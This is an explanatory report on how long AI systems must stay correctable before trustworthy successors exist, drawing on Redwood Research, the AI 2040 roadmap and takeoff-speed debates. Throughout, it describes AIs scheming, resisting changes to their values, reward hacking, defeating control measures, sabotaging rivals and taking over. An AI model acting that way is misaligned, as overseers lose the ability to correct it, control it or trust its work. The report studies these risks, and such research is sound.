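# How Long AI Must Stay Correctable Before Trustworthy Successors Exist

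## What the window is and what opens and closes it

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. Part of the field focuses on future AIs that are more capable than the people who build them and might pursue aims their developers never intended. In the worst case, the AI is scheming, meaning it hides its aims and behaves well until it can safely act on them. Developers can guard against this by setting up their systems so that a hostile AI could do little damage, or by trying to build an AI that is not hostile.

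One of the field's main strategies assumes that humans won't have to keep up this effort forever. Once people can trust some AIs to build and oversee the next ones, those AIs can take over the work. The difficult period comes before then, and its length determines how much research people can do and how many mistakes they can safely make.

The window is the time between the loss of direct control and the arrival of trustworthy successors. Humans have direct control when they can prevent or undo what an AI does even if it is working against them. A trustworthy successor is an AI that people can rely on to make later AIs safe and to manage the risks without human checking. Correction means that an AI lets people change it, retrain it or shut it down, whether or not they could force it to.

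### The bridging argument

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on ways of using AIs nobody yet trusts, describes the plan in three steps. First, developers keep AIs under control until the AIs are capable enough that they could replace the best human scientists and experts if people trusted them. Next, the controlled AIs help build systems capable, trustworthy and philosophically competent enough to take charge. Finally, those systems work out the rest, including how to align AIs more powerful than themselves. Greenblatt and his colleague Julian Stastny develop the plan at length in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026).

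Greenblatt's short version relies on control for the whole stretch before the handover, which is the point at which people let AIs do nearly all the work of building, aligning and managing later AIs. A more general argument also allows for control giving out early. It runs:

1. Direct control fails above some level of ability.
2. Correction can outlast control: an AI may go on accepting changes and shutdown at a level of ability where nobody could impose them.
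3. AIs able to do safety research can, if they are themselves trustworthy, produce successors worth trusting.
4. Therefore correction needs to bridge only the interval between the failure of control and the arrival of such successors.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, takes a similar approach in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He distinguishes an AI's motivations from its options, meaning what its situation allows it to do, and wants developers to shape both well enough that AI labour can help make the next generation of AIs safe. Direct control works on an AI's options, while correction depends on its motivations.

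The least disputed premise is that control fails at some point, and Greenblatt gives two reasons for it. First, safeguards that contain a modestly capable system will not contain one much smarter than the people who designed them. Second, the AIs' work at the handover would include setting the whole strategy for dealing with AI risk, which humans cannot check well enough for control to help. If many AIs could be made to watch one another so closely that no group of them could ever seize power, the window would never open. Greenblatt doubts that a scheme relying mainly on control would be robust enough at the handover unless already aligned AIs of about human level were running it.

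The argument depends more on the claim that trustworthy AIs can make trustworthy successors. The AIs that receive the handover must not be scheming, and they must be good at aligning the next generation, gaining time and making strategic choices, all tasks with little feedback. Greenblatt does not require them to be perfect, because he expects that AIs that start out good enough will improve their own alignment and judgement. He is fairly confident that something like this process exists, but much less sure how hard it is to start.

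Greenblatt wants AIs and their successors to stay open to correction by some group of humans or some human-run institution even after the window closes. He would also leave long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth, to people. The word "only" in the conclusion applies to the need for humans to find the errors themselves, which ends when the window closes.

### How correction differs from control

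The technical name for accepting correction is corrigibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its developers or users when they step in to correct it. The paper traces this definition to Nate Soares and colleagues (2015). It also gives a broader definition, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which the system actively helps to keep its developers or users informed and in control.

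Soares and colleagues asked for more than a working off-switch. Their conditions, set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), include that the agent does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a version of the last condition that applies directly to the window: any successor the agent builds must also obey a shutdown command. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the narrower problem of an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. An AI could meet Thornley's two conditions and still sabotage the safety research it was doing, or design a successor that ignores the button. AIs would be doing both kinds of work during the window,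 so the bridging argument depends on correctability in the broad sense.

Control and correction also require different evidence. To test control, testers need to know only what the AI is able to do, so they can have it attack the safeguards as hard as it can and see whether they hold. To find out whether an AI will accept correction, testers need to know what it would do if it could refuse. A scheming AI and a corrigible one would both behave well in the tests, which is why Greenblatt treats removing scheming as a large part of the overall difficulty.

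A corrigible superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would accept constraints that it could overcome, and it is unclear whether expecting this is even coherent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes three ways it could happen, each with a problem. The AI might truly value accepting the constraints, but then its developers would still have had to solve the alignment problem. Its architecture might make escape impossible at any level of ability, but nobody has shown how to do this. Or it might be unable to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable.

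A defender of the bridging argument can answer part of this. The argument covers only AIs at or somewhat above the level of the best human researchers, for a limited time, and not a newly built superintelligence. Willingness to be corrected is also a narrower goal than the whole of human morality, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents this as the main advantage of aiming for it. Still, developers would have to make an AI genuinely hold this one value and know that they had succeeded, and other goals tend to conflict with it. For example, an AI whose task is to cure cancer has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't do the task once it is off.

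Max Harms, a corrigibility researcher, proposes to avoid the conflict by making corrigibility the AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he called his agenda "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing AI development would be much wiser. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that Harms's version gives up something Soares and colleagues wanted, an AI that understands it may be flawed. In his version, only the people it serves keep that possibility in mind. Harms accepts this loss because an AI devoted to empowering those people would respect their wish to fix it. The loss becomes a problem when humans and the AI build the next version together, which is what they would ordinarily be doing during the window.

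Few studies have measured whether models keep accepting correction as they become more capable, and an early result is discouraging. *Utility Engineering* (2025) took pairs of outcomes, recorded which one a language model preferred, and tested how much the model valued a future in which that preference had flipped. Each model's score was the correlation between the severity of the flip and the value the model placed on that future. Larger models scored lower, meaning they were more averse to deep changes in their own values. The models date from early 2025 at the latest, and a preference about a described future is weak evidence of how a model behaves when developers actually retrain it. But the trend counts against the hope that models will keep accepting correction by default after developers can no longer impose it.

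### What marks the opening and the closing

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, distinguishes two ways humans can hand control to AIs. Humans have handed off trust once AIs could take over if they chose to, and have handed off decisions once AIs in practice make the important choices and humans merely approve them. The handoff of trust corresponds to the opening of the window. Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter that it is close to "giving up on control", except that a company might make no effort to control its present AIs and still be safe, because they are too weak to take over.

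On this account, the window may close without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo's example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario his group published in 2025. In it, an AI called Agent-4 runs as thousands of copies inside its company, helps with its own network security and is told to design its successor. He places the loss of control at that point, in September 2027. For months afterwards, even in the ending where the AIs take over, executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders, and the AIs keep obeying.

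One commenter objected that the idea has no clear threshold. A company's employees could wreck it if they all agreed to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust. The commenter added that without a threshold, no one can show that a predicted date was wrong. Kokotajlo granted that the analogy left him dissatisfied with his terms, but he still thinks the concept is testable. He had already described a range of cases, from a single agent that could easily capture a network to a mass of AIs from rival companies that would all have to collude. The objection is a good one against any precise date, but it is weaker against the idea of a window, which can open gradually as a takeover becomes easier.

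The window's closing is no easier to see. It can close only once AIs are both trustworthy and able to take the handover, and both could be true without people knowing it. Kokotajlo expects the people in charge of AI programmes to give up control too early and keep humans in the decisions too long, which would produce a period with the risks of powerful AI and few of the benefits. Greenblatt replied that giving up control could be right even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if every alternative is worse. Kokotajlo objected to treating that as reasonable, but added that they did not disagree much in substance. As this report uses the term, the window stays open after a handover to untrustworthy AIs, but humans are less able to do anything about it.

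### The two thresholds

The AI Futures Project also offers the clearest way to place the window's opening and closing on a single scale. Its *AI 2040*, whose July release was reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. An accompanying alignment roadmap, which its writers call a rough draft, deals with a harder case. One of them explains in a comment on *AI 2040* that the roadmap assumes much less lead time, which is how long the leading developer can slow down before others catch up.

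The roadmap contains two thresholds of general ability. Minimum handover capability ("Min-H") is the lowest ability at which an AI could take the handover if it were also aligned. Such an AI must at least be able to automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. An AI can reach this threshold while scheming, because the threshold concerns only ability. Maximum controllable capability ("Max-C") is the highest ability at which direct control still works with acceptable overhead. Above it, either the AI can defeat the safeguards or the safeguards take so much effort that the AI's work is no longer worth having.

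If control works up to the handover level, a developer can stop raising general ability there, keep its AIs under control, and use the pause to make them trustworthy. If it succeeds, trustworthy successors arrive before control fails, so the window shrinks to nothing. This is the roadmap's default plan, and it rests on the expectation, marked as uncertain, that control will reach that far. Even if control does, competitors may be close behind. The developer may then have to raise ability before its AIs have earned any trust, and it will pass the limit of control while the window is still open.

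If control stops short of the handover level, there is a range of ability in which AIs are strong enough to defeat the safeguards but too weak to take over safety research. In that range, safety depends entirely on the AIs remaining correctable. Developers who retrain such an AI, or ask it to help build its replacement, depend on its consent. A developer could instead halt at the limit of control, but its AIs would by definition not yet be able to take over safety research, so it would need another way forward, such as a very long pause or the emulation of human minds on computers. For a company with a short lead, the roadmap favors accepting some risk of losing control early on and saving the time for work on the handover itself.

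The handover level is therefore important, but nobody knows where it lies. Greenblatt worries that it may be high. If the job requires AIs that learn from scarce data as efficiently as top human experts do, those AIs could train on far more data than any person meets in a lifetime and might quickly become superhuman at most things. Very dangerous events would then come before a handover was possible. He tentatively thinks that the job does not require such learning ability. Developers can also move the thresholds. Better safeguards raise the level of ability at which AIs can still be controlled, and training AIs in the skills needed for safety research, such as reasoning about confusing conceptual problems, lowers the general ability required for a handover.

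### Takeoff and the three measures of length

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In a slow takeoff, people have time to study and adapt to each new level of AI before the next arrives. In a fast takeoff, new levels arrive more quickly than people can respond. In a software-only takeoff, AIs improve AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, and the better software yields more capable AIs that improve it further. Because this loop doesn't have to wait for new factories, Greenblatt considers it the most likely cause of very fast progress around the handover level. The loop can also stall if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AIs' ability to find them.

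"How long is the window?" can mean three things. Calendar time is what counts for competitors, governments and any check that a human has to perform. The rise in capability crossed is a measure of how different the AIs at the end are from those at the beginning, and so of how far a lesson learned early has to stretch. The research done is the amount of safety work that gets finished in between. The first two are connected by a simple relation:

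time = capability gap ÷ speed

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the gap is three steps, each as large as the difference between one generation of models and the next. The window lasts three months at one step a month, or three years at one step a year. The AIs' starting and final abilities are the same in both cases, so a method of correction has to keep working over the same rise in ability.

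Capability may not rise at a constant speed, so the parts of the gap can take different amounts of time. If the three steps took twelve months, six months and three months, the window would last 21 months, and the most capable of the AIs that nobody can yet trust would appear in the last three months. A deliberate pause adds calendar time without adding to the rise in capability.

How much safety research fits in the window also depends on how fast the research goes. If AI labour made it twelve times as fast, the three-month window would hold as much research as the three-year window would at the ordinary human pace (these figures are again illustrative). The two would not be equal if the work had to wait for long experiments or for humans to understand a result.

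Greenblatt uses all three measures for the period after the handover, when he thinks a lead of about a month might be enough. He compares the research needed to keep AIs trustworthy at a given level of capability with the research needed to reach that level. The ratio is one way of stating the safety tax, the extra effort or time that trustworthiness requires, and he allows that it could be negligible or as high as ten to one. The same ratio can be applied inside the window. If safety work and capability work draw on one fixed pool of effort, a tax of one to one doubles the three-month crossing to six months, and a tax of ten to one lengthens it to 33. Competitors who start six months behind and make the crossing with no safety tax would finish in month nine. The developer would finish three months before them at the lower tax and two years after them at the higher one.

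## The case that a window of months is enough

A developer whose competitors are a few months behind has little time to make any AI trustworthy. In their February 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny recommend that it hand over early, to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed for handover, rather than keep raising general ability and hope to trust stronger AIs later. The AIs it hands over to would think many times faster than people, and many copies of them would run at once, so they might do decades' worth of research in a few months.

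Greenblatt would much rather developers had more time. If they cannot get it, he thinks an early handover is probably the best strategy available, although he does not defend that claim in the post.

### Why the weakest adequate AIs

Greenblatt's main reason is that he expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme and harder to catch, particularly as they get better at reasoning without writing down steps that people could read. Weaker AIs are also easier to oversee on any given task. He suspects that, even without scheming, extra capability beyond some level makes it harder to get an AI that really pursues what people want on work they cannot check. He guesses that this level is not far above the minimum handover capability.

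An AI might go through a misaligned phase during training even if it ends up aligned, and a developer can contain a weaker AI more easily during that phase. Greenblatt also doubts that developers will always act sensibly. One that trains an AI it cannot control might deploy it even after catching it scheming. A weaker AI would also do less harm if someone stole it or an insider used it to try to seize power, though he thinks the harm would already be very large by this stage.

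Greenblatt mostly dismisses the argument that stronger AIs would finish the safety work sooner. AIs no cleverer than the top human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people, and he appeals to Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. Even if a stronger AI worked 500 times as fast as people and a weaker one only 20 times, people would still need at least a few months beforehand to work out how to make the handover safe.

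Suppose people need three months for this, and the research left for the AIs would take people 20 months. The weaker AI finishes its share in one month and the stronger one in just over a day. Choosing the stronger AI saves about one month out of four but raises the risk of scheming. The weaker AIs can also decide later whether to build and trust something stronger, after thinking about it far more than people could have. But the saving grows with the amount of research left, so the reply to the objection works only if that amount is fairly small.

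Nobody knows whether scheming rises with ability. According to a 2026 forum post that condenses Greenblatt's argument, it probably does, but the question is open. Larger models might learn from fewer examples, which would let developers train them on a small set of well-designed tasks and grade the answers more carefully. Badly graded tasks seem to be one source of scheming.

A commenter on that post had a different worry, that an AI may have goals that conflict with its developers' goals and not have noticed, because it hasn't thought carefully enough about its own. To take the handover, an AI must reason well about confusing conceptual questions, and that skill might lead it to notice the conflict. If so, a developer who picks the least capable AI that can do the job could still get one that begins to scheme after the handover.

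### How good the AIs would have to be

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt sets the target at the level of the top human experts in safety research, including their judgement on questions where feedback is poor. He mostly rejects the objection that matching these experts can't be enough because they disagree about almost everything important. He thinks judgement like that of several well-known researchers who disagree a great deal, including Kokotajlo and Soares, would probably be good enough. Poor judgement within that range might make the work perhaps five times slower, but he thinks it wouldn't greatly raise the danger as long as the AIs have a moderate amount of time. That delay would be serious for a developer with a short lead, though, because a month of research would take five months.

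Commercial pressure won't produce all of these skills. Companies have strong reasons to make AIs good at programming and at AI research that produces quick, measurable results, but much weaker reasons to make them good at strategy or philosophy, where answers are hard to score. Unless developers deliberately train the neglected skills, an AI may therefore be dangerous in many ways before it has the skills for the handover.

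Greenblatt thinks that on the default path, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that lack wisdom, competence or sufficient alignment than from AIs that scheme. He thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming when a developer tries hard and has months of lead.

### One month, after a good start

Greenblatt's estimate of how much time the AIs need after the handover is the most optimistic part of the argument. He thinks AIs that get a good start have a pretty high chance (">90%?") of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as one month. He does not derive the figure, and it does not account for how often handovers would start well.

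A month is longer than it sounds if, as Greenblatt imagines, thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies each run at perhaps 50 times human speed. One copy would then do about four years of continuous thinking in a month. He also suggests that the AIs might do only a year or two of such work, counted as one copy's continuous thinking, before building a somewhat more capable generation. That would take one to two weeks, so a month would contain two to four generations if the pace held. The one-month guess therefore depends on each generation building a successor at least as trustworthy as itself, which Greenblatt expects but cannot show.

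The months before the handover worry him more. Developers would need to test whether AIs do good work on tasks too hard for people to check, and building those tests takes human taste and labour that AIs cannot easily replace. He expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, while capabilities may still be rising fast, and much easier if they have a few years. He says a rushed handover carries "huge risks".

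A developer therefore has to divide its lead between preparing the handover and leaving time for the AIs afterwards, without knowing how much time they will need. Greenblatt would spend most of the lead on preparation. For example, a developer following his advice with a six-month lead might spend five months preparing and leave one for the AIs.

### From a safety tax to a number of months

How much lead the AIs need depends on the safety tax, which Redwood Research calls the "deference-goodness tax". This is the ratio of safety effort to capability effort. Greenblatt gets a length of time by adding up this ratio over a software-only takeoff, until either the software improvements run out or the AIs can deal with the remaining risks.

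Take invented numbers. A developer that spent everything on capability would complete a software-only takeoff in six months. With a tax of 50%, every month of capability work requires another half-month of safety work, so the takeoff lasts nine months. A competitor that pays no tax still needs six. To stay ahead, the developer must start at least three months earlier:

lead needed = tax × untaxed length of takeoff = 0.5 × 6 months = 3 months

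On the same six-month takeoff, a tax of 10% requires a lead of about 18 days, and a tax of 1,000% requires five years. A one-month lead is enough for a tax of only about 17%. If the untaxed takeoff lasted two months, the same lead would be enough for a tax of 50%. For a given tax, a faster takeoff requires a shorter lead, but it also leaves people less time to notice problems.

Greenblatt expects the tax to fall as takeoff proceeds, because safety research gains more from extra thinking than capability research does, and thinking becomes plentiful while chips do not. He also expects that someone will eventually find methods that keep working at any level of ability. Much of the tax would then come early. Suppose it is 100% for the first month's worth of capability progress and zero afterwards. The developer takes two months to make that progress, and an untaxed competitor that started one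 month behind catches up.

The AIs may avoid this by gaining more time. Greenblatt suggests that they could coordinate with foreign rivals or sabotage them, press governments to act, and give away their safety methods so that other developers become less dangerous. They would not need the whole lead at the start, provided that they kept gaining enough time for the next step. They could also reduce the tax by accepting more risk. One month could therefore be enough even when the total tax is high. But governments and rival companies would have to respond within weeks, and the AIs' faster thinking would do little to speed them up.

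### Decades of research in three months

The forum post gives the most explicit estimate of how much work the AIs would face. It describes a responsible company whose rival is three months away from a software-only takeoff. The company has to judge the risks of its own AIs, design safeguards, train successors it can trust, negotiate with the rival and with governments, and keep its own people informed. The post estimates that doing all this safely might take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the company needs a speed-up of 100 to 500 times.

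The author thinks AIs with human-level judgement could provide it, and lists the multipliers:

- Each AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person.
- Going from 1,000 people to 100,000 AIs gives another 10 to 20 times.
- Working around the clock gives three times.
- Better coordination, and better records of which ways of reasoning lead to accurate predictions, give further gains that the author does not put a number on.

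Multiplying the figures gives 1,500 to 3,000 times, well above the 500 that the largest workload requires. The author allows for some waste by assuming that a hundredfold increase in workers yields only a tenfold to twentyfold gain.

However, all of these multipliers apply only to thinking. An experiment that needs a fixed number of chips for a week still needs them for a week, and a foreign government won't reply any sooner. Amdahl's law, which supported Greenblatt's case earlier, counts against the estimate here. If just 1% of a 25-year research programme had to run at the ordinary pace, that part would take the full three months. For a 125-year programme, it would take 15 months.

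The AIs also lose most of their speed if they have to wait for people. The author considers what oversight would take to keep the chance of losing control at about 5% even if the AIs were scheming. People would have to read the AIs' research, follow their reasoning and learn the new techniques, which is roughly as hard as doing the work. Methods such as debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides for a human judge, might allow a tenfold speed-up but not a hundredfold one. Simple division shows what that means for the calendar:

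| Speed-up over human research | 25 years of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (close human checking) | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 20 times (Greenblatt's slower AI) | 15 months | 6.25 years |
| 100 times | 3 months | 15 months |
| 500 times | 18 days | 3 months |

The author concludes that the company should stop checking the AIs and let them work without waiting for approval. Nothing would then stop a schemer, so the AIs should be weak enough that the company can trust its tests of them. The author also warns that if the company delays and leaves its AIs too little time to meet the deadline, it will have to train stronger ones. Training them uses up more of its lead, so it then needs even stronger ones.

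The table shows a tension in the case for early handover. Greenblatt dismissed the need for faster AIs because he assumed the work after the handover would be short compared with the months of human preparation. But 25 years of work would take an AI at 20 times human speed 15 months, so its speed would matter a great deal. The most likely resolution is that his figure of 20, which he offers only as a "maybe", is far too low for large numbers of human-level AIs. The argument would then depend on the forum post's multipliers, whose weakness is that they cover only thinking.

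The workload figure is the weakest part of the argument, as the post's author admits. Nobody has measured it, and the author writes that the range of 100 to 500 times "doesn't fall out of anything" and that the true requirement might be only ten times. For a three-month deadline, that would mean 2.5 years of research, which AIs could do under close human checking. The argument would then support keeping that checking rather than letting AIs work unchecked.

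The author makes another simplification that favours haste, treating a handover to scheming AIs after one month as no worse than one after six, and acknowledges that this is wrong. In the extra five months, a government might step in or the competitor might have a setback, and an early handover rules out both.

### The roadmap's four phases

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen turn the argument into a schedule in the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. They write for a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, whose leaders will make real sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months, but are inclined to keep going.

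| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develops safety methods while AIs are too weak to pose a major danger directly |
| Mitigation and elicitation | When AIs make the labour in AI research about three times as productive | Keeps possibly scheming AIs under control and draws as much safety research from them as it can |
| Pause | By default, at the minimum handover capability | Stops raising general ability, works to rule out scheming and makes the AIs fit for the handover |
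| After the handover | When the AIs take over the work | Leaves strategy and research to the AIs |

The pause uses most of the lead and leaves some for the AIs afterwards. The company saves the pause for later because more capable AIs do more safety research per month, so each month of delay achieves more. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the gain from waiting to shrink beyond the minimum handover capability, because people would have to understand the AIs' results before relying on them and could not keep up.

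They allow exceptions. A company with an unusually long lead could also pause earlier. If a company's security is so poor that rivals advance mainly by stealing its work, slowing down early barely reduces its lead, because the rivals slow down too.

The roadmap's estimates suggest how much safety research could be done during the pause. Greenblatt estimates that safety research speeds up by the AI research speed-up raised to the power 0.6, so AIs that make AI research 15 times faster make safety research about five times faster. Larsen, who calls himself very uncertain, gives an 80% range of 5 to 100 times for the speed-up of AI research at the minimum handover capability. Combining the two gives a speed-up of roughly 2.6 to 16 times for safety research. A three-month pause would then allow between eight months and four years of work at the human pace, and a full year would allow 2.6 to 16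 years.

This combination is a rough illustration and may be generous, since Greenblatt expects safety research to fall somewhat further behind as AIs improve. Even so, the longest pause allows for less than the 25 years of research at the low end of the forum post's range. If that range is roughly right, the AIs would have to do most of the research after the handover, when nobody is checking it.

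What they do then depends largely on the safety tax. If trustworthy AIs cost little more to build than untrustworthy ones, the leading company can publish its methods and expect competitors to use them. If the tax stays high, competitors in a race will not accept it, and the company's AIs would have to stay ahead despite the tax or stop the others through regulation, agreements or sabotage.

Greenblatt and Larsen also consider options that need no handover. A company could stop advancing, let rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety methods for whichever company then leads, but they doubt any chief executive would agree to this. Another option is to emulate human minds on computers. They very tentatively guess that this would take three to five years of massive effort with powerful AIs, several times the longest lead the roadmap allows.

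They write that the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, and they expect companies in practice to do something much less reasonable. They recommend the plan as a way to make the best of a short lead, and both men would prefer a longer one. Greenblatt's 90% is compatible with this view because it applies only after a good start. If, for illustration, the whole plan had an even chance of ending in takeover and 90% of handovers with a good start succeeded, then at most about 56% of attempts could reach a good start, and nearly nine-tenths of the failures would come from attempts without one.

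## The case that gradual progress gives years and many corrections

Greenblatt and Larsen plan for a company that has only months, which is largely why they recommend an early handover. Other writers expect the period around human-level AI to last for years. They think people will see several generations of imperfect AIs fail without doing much lasting harm, and will fix the faults before building anything much stronger, so no single attempt would have to be right.

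### Where the expectation comes from

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, in which people built on earlier inventions over decades or centuries.

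Ten years later Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), defined the gradual view in a way that events could test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

Christiano's argument, which he states most briefly in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, has two premises. Weaker AIs will come before AIs that match people at everything, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. The weaker AIs would also have almost as large an effect on the world. He therefore expects AI that could make the economy grow 50% a year to arrive before AI that could double it in a year, probably by years rather than months. Anyone who then built an AI strong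 enough to take over would do so in a world that earlier AIs had already transformed.

Christiano thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considers the gap between chimpanzees and humans the best evidence against his view, because similar brains produced enormously different achievements. He answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas developers will train every AI to be useful. In the transcript of their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky replies that 95% of a technology need not bring even 10% of its effect. He asks where the earlier company is that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

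Economic growth is also an imperfect guide to how much time people would have for safety. Regulators and customers adapt more slowly than software, so an AI might become able to seize power before output had risen much. Progress can also be both gradual and fast, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares to the face of Mount Everest, continuous but steep. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, estimated that AIs would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AIs within a year after that.

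### Three replies to a book about extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, and that governments must stop companies from building one. An important step in their argument is that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everybody.

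Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, is sympathetic to the claim as it applies to a superintelligence built in a world like today's. But by the time anyone builds one, people may have worked with fairly powerful AIs for years and may often have seen AIs do harmful things nobody intended. The book's conclusion also requires assuming that these differences do not change the outcome. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend this assumption, and he rejects it. He still thinks that survival is uncertain and that developers are not on track to have good reason to trust their AIs, but he finds fairly modest safety measures much more promising than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

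In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier writes that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal." She thinks the book's argument works only if today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn anything useful from them, and that only a sudden jump in ability would make them that different. Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a fast takeoff. He compares AI to a dragon that can burn down a city once it is grown, however slowly it grew.

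Collier points out that AIs have spent years between the level of a village idiot and Einstein's, a range Yudkowsky once expected them to cross almost instantly. She also cites "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. Developers found ways to make such behaviour very rare, though Collier concedes that fixes for a small model from 2023 may not work on much more capable ones. Sydney could neither hide its fault nor resist correction, so developers had an easier task than they would face during the window.

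The philosopher William MacAskill also reviewed the book critically and clarified his views in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes the risk of AI takeover as between 1% and 40%, and has put his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He favours trying many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI progress at the critical stage. He asks how anyone can be confident that safety work will be insufficient when people may have help from nearly human-level AIs and extra time gained through control or through deals with misaligned AIs.

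A commenter asked why anyone should instead be confident that the work will be enough. But MacAskill's position requires only that the work reduce the risk, while the book's conclusion requires that it make almost no difference.

MacAskill is optimistic even though he expects progress to accelerate. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one year. He also gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger acceleration. His optimism therefore depends, like Greenblatt's, on people using AI help well within a short period.

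He tentatively leans towards thinking that somewhat faster AI progress today would be good, because takeoff would then begin while chips were scarcer, which would make it last longer, and society would get an earlier warning. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a similar case, which it treats as part of OpenAI's thinking. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes more cautiously that slow takeoff is more likely to end well but not clearly safer in every respect.

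### What years of human-level AI would add

A 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, about an essay by MIRI, produced the clearest list of what people could do with the extra years. One critic of the essay imagined AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research, computer security and all remote jobs, which existed for several years before wildly superhuman ones. Those years would provide:

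- Open warning, because everyone could see how important AI had become.
- Subjects to experiment on, so that researchers could find out when severe misalignment appears and try out ways to prevent it.
- Labour for research on alignment and related problems.
- Help in guarding against stronger AIs, including human-level AIs that could do jobs nobody would trust a superintelligence with.

The human-level AIs might be misaligned too, but the critic thought people could probably control them.

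Very fast AIs could do much of the work within months. The other benefits of gradual progress depend more on calendar time, which the plan for a three-month handover lacks most.

A defender of the essay asked whether a three-year window for working on nearly human-level AIs would really change the conclusion. A critic replied that it would make the chance of takeover much harder to analyse, and that after analysis takeover seemed about a third as likely, for example 30% instead of 90%. The critic did not show the analysis, so the figure is mainly useful as a sign of how much the length of the window matters to people on this side.

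Another defender of the essay doubted that anyone could predict the shape of the window well enough to rely on it, and expected the various plans for using it to fail together, which makes having many plans less reassuring. If five plans each have an independent one-in-five chance of preventing a takeover, at least one succeeds about two times in three. If they all depend on the same uncertain assumption, the chance may be no better than one in five. Most of the benefits listed above share the assumption that the human-level AIs either want to help or cannot successfully pretend to.

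Greenblatt quantified that assumption, giving about a 60% chance that AIs won't scheme in the vast majority of situations until somewhat after they surpass the top human experts at nearly everything. His estimate assumes that developers do a moderate amount of the kind of trial and error they already do, and that they build AIs in a way that turns out to make scheming unnatural.

He put the chance of a good outcome by this route at about 35%. That requires late scheming, a decent amount of time at this level of ability, AIs that do reasonably good conceptual research, and a handover that goes well. Dividing the 35% by his probability of late scheming gives about 58%, so even with late scheming he thinks the other conditions are only a little more likely than not to hold. He adds some probability for cases in which the conditions hold less fully and people make more effort, and describes the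 overall prospect as closer to a coin toss than to near-certain doom.

### Two abilities that may arrive apart

In the same discussion, Shlegeris gave a reason to expect gradual progress to help. A takeover requires AIs that both want to take over and are able to, and he sees no strong reason for the desire and the ability to appear at about the same level of capability.

If AIs become able to overpower humanity long before they want to, people will for a while have AIs that are better than they are at everything and are not plotting against them. Those AIs can help with alignment before the dangerous ones exist. If AIs start plotting long before they are strong enough to succeed, people can study them, try a remedy, see whether the plotting stops, and try another if it doesn't. Shlegeris notes that individual people are often clever enough to plot against others without being able to overpower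 humanity.

It would be bad if AIs became able to take over soon after they started wanting to, because a fast takeoff would then leave researchers little time to experiment on AIs that plot against them but would fail. Shlegeris calls his arguments plausible rather than robust, and says such experiments face real difficulties and may not work.

Developers already struggle with reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how its work is scored. A critic of Yudkowsky's position thought that if developers found methods that stopped it, and those methods kept working as AIs slowly improved until they could basically replace AI researchers, careful researchers could probably rely on the methods for one more tenfold increase in effective compute. Researchers could test this in advance by deliberately making the scoring worse and checking whether the methods still worked. But the critic expected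 AI companies to be far more reckless in practice.

### If no single system decides the outcome

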